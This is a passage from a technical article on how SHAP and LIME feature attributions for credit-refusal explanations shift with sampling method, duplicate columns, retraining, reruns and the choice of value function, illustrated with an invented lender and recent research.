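| Conditional sampling | 4.8 | 6.6 | −5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 15.9 |

The strongest reason for refusal is the missed payment in the first and third rows and the high credit use in the other two. In every row, the attributions add up to the model's output minus the reference output, so the sums differ because the reference output differs.

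In the second row, the missed payment has an attribution of zero because the reference person also missed one. That person scores 42, so the lender would have approved them. An approved applicant is a natural reference for explaining a refusal, but different approved applicants can produce different lists of top features.

Under marginal sampling, a fact gets a smaller attribution the more common it is. The missed payment gets 12 × (1 − 0.5), or 6 points, and high credit use gets 9 × (1 − 0.4), or 5.4. Conditional sampling reverses the order, because every applicant with high credit use also has a missed payment. The average score is 40.1 for all applicants, 49.7 for those with a missed payment and 51.5 for those with high credit use. High credit use therefore adds 11.4 points if it comes before the missed payment and 1.8 if it comes after, an average of 6.6. The missed payment adds 9.6 points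 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 4.8.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes another variant, joint-marginal sampling, which draws each absent feature separately instead of copying them all from one record. Fraud analysts rated it the clearest of the eight formulations they compared. Its results differ from those of ordinary marginal sampling only when absent features are related to each other and interact in the model. If the short history and the many applications always occurred together, copying whole records would give them 3.5 and 2.5 points, and drawing them separately would give them 4.5 and 3.5.

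Tree SHAP also has its own method for handling absent features, which divides them between a tree's branches. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of the software offer both this method and marginal sampling, and use marginal sampling by default. Someone reproducing a list of top features therefore needs to know which method was used, as well as the model and the data.

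### Faithful to the model or faithful to the data

Researchers disagree about whether marginal or conditional sampling is better, partly because the two measure different things. Sarpong and Commey describe marginal sampling as measuring how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its reference value. Conditional sampling measures how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value. The two are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

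A linear model shows how they come apart. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) points out that when features are correlated, knowing one changes what to expect of the others, so credit moves between them. Take the model au + bw, where u and w are normally distributed inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The marginal value of u is au. Its conditional value is

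φ_u = au + (ρ/2)(bu − aw)

If b is 0, the model ignores w, but the conditional value of w is ρaw/2 and not zero.

The main objection to conditional sampling is that it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Suppose the lender sends a late-payment letter after every missed payment and records this, but the scoring formula ignores that field. Marginal sampling gives the letter a value of 0. Conditional sampling gives 3.2 points each to the letter and the missed payment, and lowers the value for high credit use from 6.6 to 5.0. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), researchers treated marginal sampling as a convenient approximation to conditional sampling until 2020, when Sundararajan and Najmi, and Janzing and colleagues, argued that it might be the better choice because it always gives unused features zero.

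The list from conditional sampling also can't show whether a model uses the missed payment or the letter. A second model that uses the letter field and ignores the missed payment would give every real applicant the same score as the first model, so conditional sampling would give both models the same list.

Marginal sampling has the opposite fault, because it can give different lists for two models that score every real applicant identically. Suppose the lender's formula also included the term 8x₂(1 − x₁), which adds 8 points for high credit use without a missed payment. Nobody in the lender's data has that combination, so no real score would change. But marginal sampling creates the combination when it pairs the applicant's high credit use with other people's payment records. The value for the missed payment falls from 6 points to 4, and the value for high credit use rises from 5.4 to 7.4,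 so high credit use becomes the top reason. Conditional values stay the same. A trained model can easily contain a term like this by accident.

Covert and colleagues argue more generally that conditional sampling is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the axioms of probability. The lender's example shows how marginal sampling is inconsistent with them. Applicants with a missed payment have an average score of 49.7, and conditional sampling uses that figure when the missed payment is the only known feature. Marginal sampling uses 46.1, because it assumes that 40% of these applicants have high credit use, when 80% do.

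Several researchers also object to marginal values on practical grounds. Sarpong and Commey cite Aas, Jullum and Løland, who argued that in risk management these values give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, adds that a model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance. But conditional values can be hard to estimate, because few or no records may match an applicant on several features at once. The software must then estimate what matching applicants would be like, and a poor estimate changes the list of top features. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that two packages with conditional estimators give no confidence intervals with established guarantees for the resulting importances.

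Marginal values seem more useful for explaining a loan refusal, because the late-payment letter had no effect on the score. Conditional values suit an auditor who suspects that a harmless-looking field stands in for a sensitive one. But marginal values are reliable only if the model behaves sensibly on unrealistic inputs, so when features are strongly correlated, that behaviour is worth checking before trusting the list of top features.

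*RelShap* (2026) combines conditional and marginal sampling for cases where one feature determines another but not the reverse. Its example is a model αX₁ + βX₂ in which X₁ determines X₂, and the features average 4.5 and 2.5. When only X₁ is known, the method fills in the matching X₂. When only X₂ is known, it uses marginal sampling. This moves half of X₂'s credit to X₁. With α = 1, β = 3, X₁ = 6 and X₂ = 4, the marginal values are 1.5 and 4.5 and the new values are 3.75 and 2.25, so the top feature changes again, from X₂ to X₁.

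### One fact in several columns

Duplicate columns can change the list even with a fixed reference and an exact calculation. Suppose three credit agencies each reported the missed payment, so the lender's data holds it in three identical columns, and the formula gives 4 points to each column instead of 12 points to one. Every applicant's score stays the same, but with the original reference the SHAP values are now 4, 4, 4, 9, −10, 3, 7 and 5.

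The three features that raise the risk most are now high credit use, the short history and the many applications. They account for 21 of the 46 points in the absolute total, or 46%. Before, the top three were the missed payment, high credit use and the short history, which accounted for 28 points, or 61%. The missed payment was the strongest reason for the refusal and is no longer on the list. If the letter gave four reasons, the missed payment would be fourth, with 4 points instead of 12.

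The lower share is a warning, but it isn't enough to identify the cause, since a model that really spread its score over many facts would also have a low share. The formula could also put all 12 points on one column instead of dividing them equally, and the missed payment would return to the top of the list. Both versions predict equally well, so training doesn't favor either one.

Adding up the copies' values solves the problem here, since 4 + 4 + 4 is 12, but it doesn't always work. Under conditional sampling, the late-payment letter was in effect a copy of the missed payment. The pair's combined value was 6.4, while the missed payment alone had a value of 4.8 before the letter field was added. The extra 1.6 came from the value previously assigned to high credit use. When columns share information with other features, it is safer to treat the copies as a single feature and recalculate the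 SHAP values.

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of duplicate features by copying one sensor's column in data on human movement. SHAP gave 0.33 to the original and 0.31 to the copy. Two other common methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, also split the credit almost equally. The researchers' preferred method, MCIR, merged the two columns. However, they report that MCIR's instability score is zero by construction, so its perfect scores in their benchmark are weak evidence that it explains models well.

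Partial duplication is more common and harder to spot. In Pratama and Tseng's lending model, a flag for an earlier default ranks sixteenth of 17 features by SHAP, although it is one of the leading predictors in a simple logistic regression on the same data. The ensemble relies instead on the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflects the applicant's credit history and interest rate, so SHAP assigns the credit to the grade. A letter based on these values wouldn't mention the earlier default, although the default influenced the decision through the grade. Grouping columns can't fix this, because the grade combines several facts.

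### Retraining the model

Correlated features also make the list depend on the training run. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated in lending data. When the model is trained twenty times on the same data, with only the random seed changed, income can rank first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the other half.

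They prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a larger attribution. It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it decides every pair and leaves no ties. This sense of "complete" differs from both the sum property and a subset's share.

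The proof is short. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces one that relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first. A stable ranking must put the same one first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models. The theorem assumes that training can produce both models, so its practical importance depends on how often this happens. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and regard this as a lower bound because their test could miss many cases.

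How unevenly a single model divides credit between two correlated features depends on how it is trained. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. If two features carry nearly the same information, the one that the first tree happens to split on captures most of the shared signal, and later trees gain little from splitting on the other. In theory, the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.3 times as much at a correlation of 0.9. The experiments showed a milder effect at that correlation, with trees splitting on the favoured feature 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, depending on their depth. In a random forest, each tree is trained independently, so the imbalance shrinks as the forest grows.

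Caraker and colleagues show that conditional SHAP values don't avoid the problem when the two features have equal causal effects. They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the absolute SHAP values. In their tests, this reduced the rate of ranking flips to below 1%, and interchangeable features come out tied. Averaging is a good way to find out which features a type of model tends to use. It is less suitable for explaining a refusal, because the refusal came from one particular model, and the average may highlight features that model hardly relied on.

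Retraining matters much less when features are independent. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) simulated 10,000 credit scores from a linear formula with four independent inputs and trained five types of model on them. The SHAP summaries varied by a few points. All five models ranked the number of credit inquiries first and the length of credit history second, as the true formula does. Two models swapped the last two features, whose true values were 24 and 25, which shows that near-ties are easy to reverse. Li argues that the differences can only grow with more complex relationships, but the example doesn't test that.

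### Rerunning the explanation

Even with the same trained model, the list can change, because marginal sampling normally uses a small random set of records instead of the whole dataset. In the lender's formula, which involves no training, the missed payment leads high credit use by 6 points to 5.4 when averaged over all applicants. If the lender averages over 100 random records instead, high credit use ranks higher in about one run in 20. With 25 records, this happens in about one run in six.

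*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, January 2026) measured the problem on two credit datasets, a diabetes dataset and an income dataset. The researchers used one random seed to train the model and another to choose SHAP's reference records. By fixing one seed and varying the other, they could tell whether a changed list came from a different model or only from a different SHAP calculation. For each test case, they ran SHAP five times, usually with 100 reference records, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

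These are the results for a type of neural network designed for tables, with the trained model unchanged:

| Dataset | Test cases | Top feature differs somewhere among five runs | Top feature differs between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, two-thirds of borrowers could get a different top reason simply because the lender ran the software again. The dataset has only ten features, few enough for the calculation to cover every subset, so the differences came from the choice of reference records. Adding reference records reduces the disagreement, but slowly. Two runs disagreed on the top three features in 49% of comparisons with 100 records and in 19% with 1,600.

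In general, the lists of top features were more sensitive to retraining on the two small datasets and to the choice of reference records on the two large ones. This is probably because retraining on a large dataset produces similar models, while 100 reference records are still only a rough summary of the data. Tree-based models gave more consistent lists than neural networks.

A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable list either. Hwang and colleagues describe a German Credit applicant whom the network gave a 94% chance of being a bad risk. Over five runs, no feature reached the top three more than three times, and the applicant's credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh. This case is extreme, as the median applicant in that dataset had three features that were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

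Many earlier studies missed the problem because they measured the distance between two lists of SHAP values, the square root of the sum of squared differences. If a second run for the invented applicant gave the short history 5.9 instead of 7 and the many applications 6.1 instead of 5, the distance between the runs would be 1.6, only 8% of the original list's distance from a list of zeros. But the many applications would replace the short history among the top three reasons. Near-ties are common in the middle of a ranking, so tiny changes in SHAP values often change which features make the top list.

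Hwang and colleagues measured changes in the top three features with the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the share of features on either list that appear on both. The distance is 0 if no features change, 0.5 if one does, 0.8 if two do and 1 if all three do. They compared this distance and the size-based distance with separate benchmarks for random variation. With at least 100 reference records, the size-based distance exceeded its benchmark in fewer than 0.3% of comparisons on every dataset, while the top-three distance often exceeded its benchmark.

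That contrast is partly an effect of the benchmarks. The benchmark for size is the distance we would expect if the same amount of credit were scattered over the features largely at random, which is a very low standard for an explanation. The benchmark for the top three is so strict that any change in membership counts. The raw frequencies are stronger evidence because they don't depend on either benchmark.

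Summarising the reference data as 100 typical points, found with k-means clustering, made the lists of top features much more consistent from run to run, but not always more accurate. In many of the tests, the runs shared the same error, and their lists differed more from the result with the full training data as the reference than lists from randomly sampled records did.

Hwang and colleagues also reran conditional SHAP on the diabetes data. Two runs agreed on the top three features in 84% of comparisons, compared with 77% for marginal sampling. This is weak evidence that conditional sampling is more consistent, because the two methods' settings also differed in other ways, but it does show that conditional sampling is noisy too.

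### Guaranteeing the top few features

Sampling error is the easiest of these problems to control, since more computation reduces it. Kariyappa, Tsepenekas and colleagues (*SHAP@k*, AAAI 2024) asked how much computation it takes to be nearly certain of the top k features without estimating every SHAP value precisely. They set k to 4, the most reasons that lenders in the United States usually give for denying credit.

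The guarantee has two parameters, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. Let φ_k be the kth highest SHAP value. With probability at least 1 − δ, every feature on the list has a SHAP value of at least φ_k − ε, and every feature left off has a value of at most φ_k + ε. If two features have values within ε of φ_k, one run may therefore list the first and another run the second.

Sampling until every feature's confidence interval is narrower than ε wastes effort on features whose place on the list is no longer in doubt. Kariyappa and colleagues avoid this with a method that borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each step takes more samples for only two features: the one on the list with the lowest lower bound and the one off the list with the highest upper bound. Sampling stops when that upper bound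 exceeds that lower bound by no more than ε.

For the invented applicant and a list of three, the two features in doubt are the short history, which contributes 7 points on average, and the many applications, which contribute 5. Only these two contributions vary from one feature order to another, by 4 points above or below their averages. With a tolerance of half a point, narrowing each feature's ordinary 95% interval to that width takes 984 samples per feature. The new rule stops after about 40 per feature, because the 2-point gap between the averages allows much wider intervals.

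The reductions were similar on real credit data. With ε at 0.005 and δ at one in a million, the average number of model runs needed to explain a German Credit refusal fell from about 2.1 million to 52,000, and the time fell from 3.5 seconds to 0.09. On Give Me Some Credit, the number of runs fell from 108,000 to 4,300. A variant that also guarantees the order of the four features needs up to slightly more than twice as many runs.

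The guarantee covers only sampling error, for one model and one reference. Kariyappa and colleagues used a single approved applicant as the reference. For the invented applicant, the method would correctly certify the missed payment as the top reason if the reference had no missed payment, and high credit use if the reference had one. If the missed payment were recorded across three columns, the method would certify a top three that leaves out the missed payment. After retraining, it would certify whatever list the new model gave.

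Encoding can have a similar effect. The German Credit data had 61 columns in this experiment but 16 features in Hwang and colleagues' study, which explained each fact as a whole instead of splitting it into yes-or-no columns. The top four of the 61 columns may not come from the four most important facts.

### SHAP against LIME

Changing the explanation method can alter the list more than any random seed. LIME fits its linear model to altered copies of the input, with more weight on those closest to the original. Pratama and Tseng write the fitting problem as minimising

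Σ_z exp(−‖z − x‖²/σ²) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, g is the linear model, σ sets the width of the neighbourhood and Ω penalises complicated models.

The two methods can disagree even when both are calculated exactly. If σ is so small that only copies with a single feature removed count, and the penalty is negligible, LIME's coefficients are the effects of removing each feature from the full application. For the invented applicant they are 12, 9, −10, 3, 11 and 9. The short history moves ahead of high credit use because LIME gives it all of its joint effect with the many applications, while SHAP gives it half. Neither list is a mistake, since the two methods measure different things about the same formula.

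In Pratama and Tseng's lending model, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. On the eight shared features, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation) was 0.43, too low to distinguish from chance with so few features. SHAP rankings for the five separate models inside the ensemble had an average correlation of 0.78. The lower agreement between SHAP and LIME may come partly from the samples, because they ran LIME on half as many applicants as SHAP.

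Pratama and Tseng's system averages the two methods' scores to choose the four features that go into the language model's prompt. They now doubt this design, because when the two methods rank the same features in a different order, the average reflects how the scores were scaled, not a consensus. They suggest combining the sets of features instead, which would at least show where the methods agree.

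High agreement between explanations may also hide real differences between models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) explained 27 similarly accurate models of wine quality. LIME named the same top feature for all of them on practically every input, while SHAP's top feature differed in about a tenth of the comparisons between models. The paper attributes LIME's consistency to its simple local fits, which tend to find the same dominant feature whichever model they approximate.

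LIME's rankings also vary from run to run. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested whether grouping one numeric feature, such as age, into bands changes the ranking. With three equal bands, age moved by at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP and 62% under LIME, but the top one, three and five features were typically unchanged. Rerunning LIME on the unbanded data changed its ranking more than the bands did. The median rank correlation was 0.944 between runs, compared with at least 0.986 between the banded and unbanded versions.

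With so many defensible settings to choose from, a provider can also steer an explanation towards or away from particular features.

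## Complete attributions that say little about the model

Suppose the lender settles every choice that can change the list by training one model, fixing one reference and calculating the SHAP values exactly. Its letter prints all six values, which add up to 26. Three groups of researchers argue that an applicant could still learn very little from such a list. One group wants an explanation to identify the features that guarantee the prediction, another wants it to help people predict what a change would do, and the third wants it to narrow down which model made the decision.

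### A decisive feature with a value of zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with three features. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are 12 possible inputs. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is 4 for one input with feature 2 equal to 0, 7 for one input with feature 2 equal to 1, and 0 for the other four. Feature 3 is 0 or 1 in the inputs that give 4 and 7.

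The prediction to explain is the model's output of 1 for the input (1, 1, 2). If feature 1 keeps its value, changing features 2 and 3 cannot change the output, so feature 1 is the only minimal sufficient reason.

To calculate SHAP values, Létoffé and colleagues treat all 12 inputs as equally likely and average the output over those that match the known features:

| Known features | Average output |
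|---|---|
| None | 17/12 |
| Feature 2 | 5/3 |
| Feature 3 | 1/2 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 1/2 |
| Feature 1, alone or with others | 1 |

Feature 1 comes first in two of the six possible orders and lowers the average from 17/12 to 1, a credit of −5/12 each time. In the order where it follows feature 2 alone, its credit is −2/3. In the other three orders, feature 3 comes earlier, and feature 1 raises the average from 1/2 to 1, a credit of 1/2 each time. The six credits add up to zero, so feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0. Feature 2 has a SHAP value of 1/12, and feature 3 has one of −1/2.

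The list has the sum property because 1/12 − 1/2 = −5/12, which equals the prediction of 1 minus the reference output of 17/12. Features 2 and 3 therefore account for 100% of both the net and the absolute total, and feature 3 alone accounts for 86% of the absolute total. A chart of these two features would look complete but omit the only feature that matters.

With feature 1 alone, the model outputs 1, which is exactly the prediction, while with only features 2 and 3 it outputs 1/2 on average. The completeness gap for feature 1 is 5/12, as large as the total that the attributions divide among the features.

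Létoffé and colleagues conclude from examples like this that SHAP can mislead people even when the calculation is exact. People read a SHAP value as a feature's importance for the prediction, with zero meaning no importance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. But SHAP can give zero to a feature that decides the prediction and credit to irrelevant ones.

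### Averages and guarantees

An obvious objection is that somebody picked the outputs 4 and 7 to make the value come out at zero. That is true. If a and b stand for those two outputs, the SHAP value of feature 1 is

φ₁ = (18 − a − 2b) ÷ 36

With both outputs at 0, the list becomes 1/2, 0, 0, as most people would expect. With both at 10, feature 1 gets −1/3. These changes affect only inputs where feature 1 is 0, so they don't affect why this input gets a 1. A SHAP value of exactly zero will be rare in a trained model, but the example also works without one. If the 7 were a 6, feature 1 would get 1/18, only 10% of the absolute total, and feature 3 would still dominate the list.

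Another objection is that the example averages class labels as if they were quantities. Létoffé and colleagues answer it with models whose inputs and outputs are real numbers. In one, both inputs lie between −0.5 and 1.5. The output is x₁ if x₁ is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it is x₂ − 2 if x₂ is below 0.5 and x₂ + 1 if not. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and x₁ alone determines it, yet x₁ gets an attribution of 0 and x₂ gets 1/2. That model is discontinuous, so they also built a continuous one. Its output is x₁ plus (x₁ − 1) times a factor that depends on x₂. The added term is zero when x₁ is 1, so x₂ can't affect the output there, but x₁ still gets an attribution of 0.

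When the outputs are classes, though, we can avoid this problem by using SHAP to explain whether the output is 1 instead of its numerical value. The outputs 0, 4 and 7 then all count as "not 1", and the SHAP values for the three-feature model are 1/2, 0, 0.

A defender of SHAP can also accept all these calculations but reject the conclusion, because a SHAP value is an average change in the model's expected output. In the three-feature model, learning feature 1 lowers the expected output in three orders and raises it in the other three. These changes cancel, so its SHAP value is correctly zero, and the error lies only in using that value to decide which features guarantee the prediction.

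A smaller example shows that the two questions can have different answers even for a yes-or-no model. Suppose a model returns 1 if either of two facts is true. Each fact is true of half the population, independently of the other, and only the first is true of the person concerned. The first fact guarantees the 1, so the second is irrelevant in the logical sense. SHAP gives 3/8 to the first fact and −1/8 to the second. The −1/8 is correct, because the second fact being false lowers a person's chance of a 1 when the first is unknown.

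This reply successfully defends the arithmetic, but anyone who accepts it must give up the usual reading of the list, which is that the features with the largest SHAP values determined the model's output.

Létoffé and colleagues quote a different kind of defence, based on discoveries that relied on SHAP and on the more than 34,000 citations Lundberg and Lee's paper had received by May 2025. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with the tool. The first point is fair, but the second would be stronger with evidence of how often decisive features get low SHAP values in trained models, which constructed examples can't provide.

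### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function and keep Shapley's rule. Their replacement is

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature now gets credit in an order only if the model's output becomes guaranteed when that feature is added. In the three-feature model, that feature is always feature 1, so the corrected scores are 1, 0 and 0. The scores add up to 1 for any model whose output can vary.

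The new value function has three properties that averages lack. A feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores stay the same if someone relabels the other outputs, for example by turning the 7 into a 10, and they make sense for outputs with no numerical order, such as types of disease.

For a numerical output, somebody has to decide how far it may move and still count as the same prediction. That choice matters a great deal for the invented applicant:

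| Feature | SHAP value | Corrected score for the refusal | Corrected score for a risk score within 3 points of 56 | Corrected score for exactly 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ Missed payment | 12 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| x₂ High credit use | 9 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| x₃ Long employment | −10 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| x₄ Recent move | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| x₅ Short credit history | 7 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| x₆ Many recent applications | 5 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |

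Each column has only one minimal sufficient reason, so the facts in it share the credit equally. Unlike the SHAP list, the corrected scores for the refusal identify the four facts that guarantee it. But they no longer show that the missed payment mattered more than the many applications, or that long employment counted in the applicant's favour.

With the corrected scores, a subset that has 100% of the total contains every relevant feature, so it guarantees the prediction. A subset with a smaller share still may or may not guarantee it. Three of the applicant's four reasons hold 75% of the total but don't guarantee the prediction. If a lender refused anyone with either of two facts, an applicant with both would get 1/2 for each, and either fact alone would guarantee the refusal.

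In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) implemented the idea in a program called nuSHAP. Like the usual estimators, it samples random orders of the features, and it samples enough to keep the error of each score below 0.0015 with 98.5% probability. Irrelevant features always get exactly zero, because they receive no credit in any order.

To run faster, nuSHAP checks for guarantees only within a sample of inputs and their outputs. It accepts a set of features if all sampled inputs with the same values for those features have the same prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are accurate for the sample but may not match the model.

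They compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using the inputs that the SHAP software had generated. Their measure of agreement covers the top five features and gives most weight to the top three. Average agreement was 0.84 on a flower dataset with four features, 0.37 on an income dataset with 14, 0.05 on a dataset with 85, and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all the tests.

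The results are weaker evidence than they seem. Marques-Silva and colleagues find it surprising that agreement never reached 1, but their measure can't reach 1 because it stops at five features. Two identical lists score 1 − 0.5⁵, or 0.97, and with only four features they score 0.94. The highest scores were 0.97 for two of the datasets with six features and 0.94 for the flower dataset, so some of the lists probably matched perfectly.

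The comparison also uses nuSHAP as the standard, so it measures how far two definitions of importance differ. This is clearest on two of the datasets with six yes-or-no features, where the samples covered nearly all 64 possible inputs and sampling error had little effect. Average agreement was 0.53 on one and 0.70 on the other. So the choice of value function changes the ranking in practice, even for small models.

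### Guessing what a change would do

An applicant may care less about what guaranteed the refusal than about what to change before applying again. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether attributions can answer that kind of question for small changes to one feature, with everything else about the person held fixed.

Their results cover every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if it has the sum property for every model, input and reference. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. The common marginal form of SHAP meets both conditions. So does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the reference to the input. Plain gradients, which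 give only the slope at the input, are not complete.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in *Nature*, which inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. But a complete attribution compares the person with the reference data, so it depends on what the model does far from the person. If the model is flexible enough, its behaviour there can produce any attribution, whatever it does nearby. The attribution alone therefore can't show how the model behaves near the person.

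In a version of the loan example, a lender scores people on credit use alone, which is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across its applicants. An applicant at 60% scores 56, and the average score is 30, so the attribution is 26. Between 50% and 70% credit use, the score rises by one point per percentage point in one model and falls by one point in another. Both models average 56 over that range, so if their scores elsewhere average 23.5, both average 30 overall and the attribution is 26 in each. Cutting credit use to 55% would lower the applicant's score to 51 under the first model and raise it to 61 under the second.

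Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result in the language of statistical tests. Imagine a rule that looks at an attribution and decides whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Specificity is the rule's probability of being right about a rising model, and sensitivity its probability of being right about a falling one, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. For any such rule,

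specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "rising" scores 1 and 0. No rule based on a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to do better than these. The same is true for any other pair of behaviours, such as a model that responds to a feature and one that ignores it.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that follow any chosen pattern near the person and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this assumption, but linear models don't, and for them the attributions identify the model's behaviour correctly. The reference data must also include values outside the range of changes in question. The feature must take more than a few values, so the theorem doesn't cover the invented lender's yes-or-no facts.

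The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained models may not be worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result and experiments. For the average case, they take the curves axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, and check whether the attribution at x = 1 has the same sign as the slope there. If the reference average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1, the signs disagree for 25% to 50% of the curves.

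The experiments used eight datasets, with ten neural networks trained on each and 20 test cases taken from each. One task was to judge from the attribution whether the output would be higher if a feature went up or down by up to 10% of its range. The other was to identify the features to which the output is unusually sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

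The tabular results are more informative than the image results. On images, the researchers asked about single pixels, but the SHAP software estimated values by blocking out groups of pixels, so SHAP was unlikely to succeed. The tabular networks were small and trained in the ordinary way, and users could not know in advance whether an attribution would help.

SHAP's users could answer that a value measures the effect of a feature's difference from the reference, not the slope at the applicant's present position. For a fact that is only true or false, the two are nearly the same, because the only possible change is to the reference value. Removing the invented applicant's missed payment lowers the score by exactly its SHAP value of 12. Interactions can still make the two differ. The applicant's many recent applications have a SHAP value of 5, but removing them lowers the score by 9. Applicants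 usually change their income, debt or credit use in small steps, and the attribution is a poor guide to the effect of those steps.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a plainer method, which is to change the feature and run the model again. They calculate how many runs it takes to find out whether the output responds to a feature. Suppose that the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, that the feature may move by up to δ, and that a response of size ε matters. After n runs at random points, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real response with probability

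1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can move together, so the same settings take about 20,000 runs for ten features. A lender with a fast model can do that many runs for one applicant. Applicants usually can't, because they have no access to the model.

### Which models an explanation rules out

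Both arguments so far concern whether an explanation reveals a particular fact about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an explanation provides any information at all beyond the prediction.

They start with a class of models that could have made the decision, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. Learning the prediction rules out every model that gives this applicant a different score. Learning the explanation also rules out models that give the same score but have a different explanation. An explanation is informative if the remaining class of models is less complex than the class left by the prediction alone.

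The measure of complexity is how well a class can fit random noise. Take n random inputs x₁ to xₙ, toss a coin for each to get a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the model in the class F that matches the labels best:

Rₙ(F) = average over inputs and labels of max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)

This quantity is called the Rademacher complexity. A class of models that can match any labels has the highest possible value, and knowing only that a model belongs to that class isn't enough to predict its outputs on new inputs.

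An explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative. A decision tree's output is constant between splits, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. If the explanation is the slope at the applicant's position, learning that it is zero rules out only the trees that split exactly there. The remaining trees can fit noise just as well, so the applicant learns nothing useful. By contrast, the slope and the prediction together determine the whole of a linear model.

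The main negative result for SHAP is that exact SHAP values are never informative for decision trees of unlimited depth with continuous features, whatever the tree, applicant or number of test inputs. Günther and colleagues use the fact that SHAP values under marginal sampling depend only on the overall average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If one feature is income to the last cent, a randomly drawn person has practically no chance of sharing it. A deep tree can therefore put each of the n test inputs into its own tiny leaf, give each leaf any label, and use the rest of the tree to produce the required SHAP values.

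Günther and colleagues prove that the result also holds for models without interactions, namely sums of deep trees that each use one feature. This is the best case for SHAP, because each value is exactly that feature's own contribution, measured from its average. But we still can't infer anything about an income of $50,100 from the SHAP value at $50,000, because a deep tree's output can jump between the two.

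However, SHAP values are informative for one simple class of models, trees with a fixed maximum depth, given enough test inputs. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. If fitting the test labels takes all of them, the tree has none left to adjust its output on other inputs, and its average output may conflict with the average that the SHAP values imply.

This positive result is weaker than it looks because the proof, as Günther and colleagues outline it, uses only the sum of the SHAP values, which reveals the reference output. The result would also hold for a list that split the total equally among all the features, like the flat list of 26/6 points each, or for a single sentence in the letter stating the average score.

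The invented lender example shows that being "informative" is a weak requirement. The lender's six yes-or-no facts divide applicants into 64 groups, and Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for models that are constant on a known grid of this kind, given at least 63 test inputs. Yet the three lenders with the same SHAP list make different decisions once the applicant changes one fact. A SHAP list can therefore pass this test without answering the applicant's question, which makes failing it serious.

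Günther and colleagues discuss the objection that a local explanation should give the reasons for one decision and need not help anyone reconstruct the model. They reply that every practical method probes the model on other inputs, so its explanations already depend on the model's behaviour there, and that nobody can judge a method from a single explanation. These points explain why they set up the test as they did, but they don't show that a person needs to predict other people's scores to understand their own.

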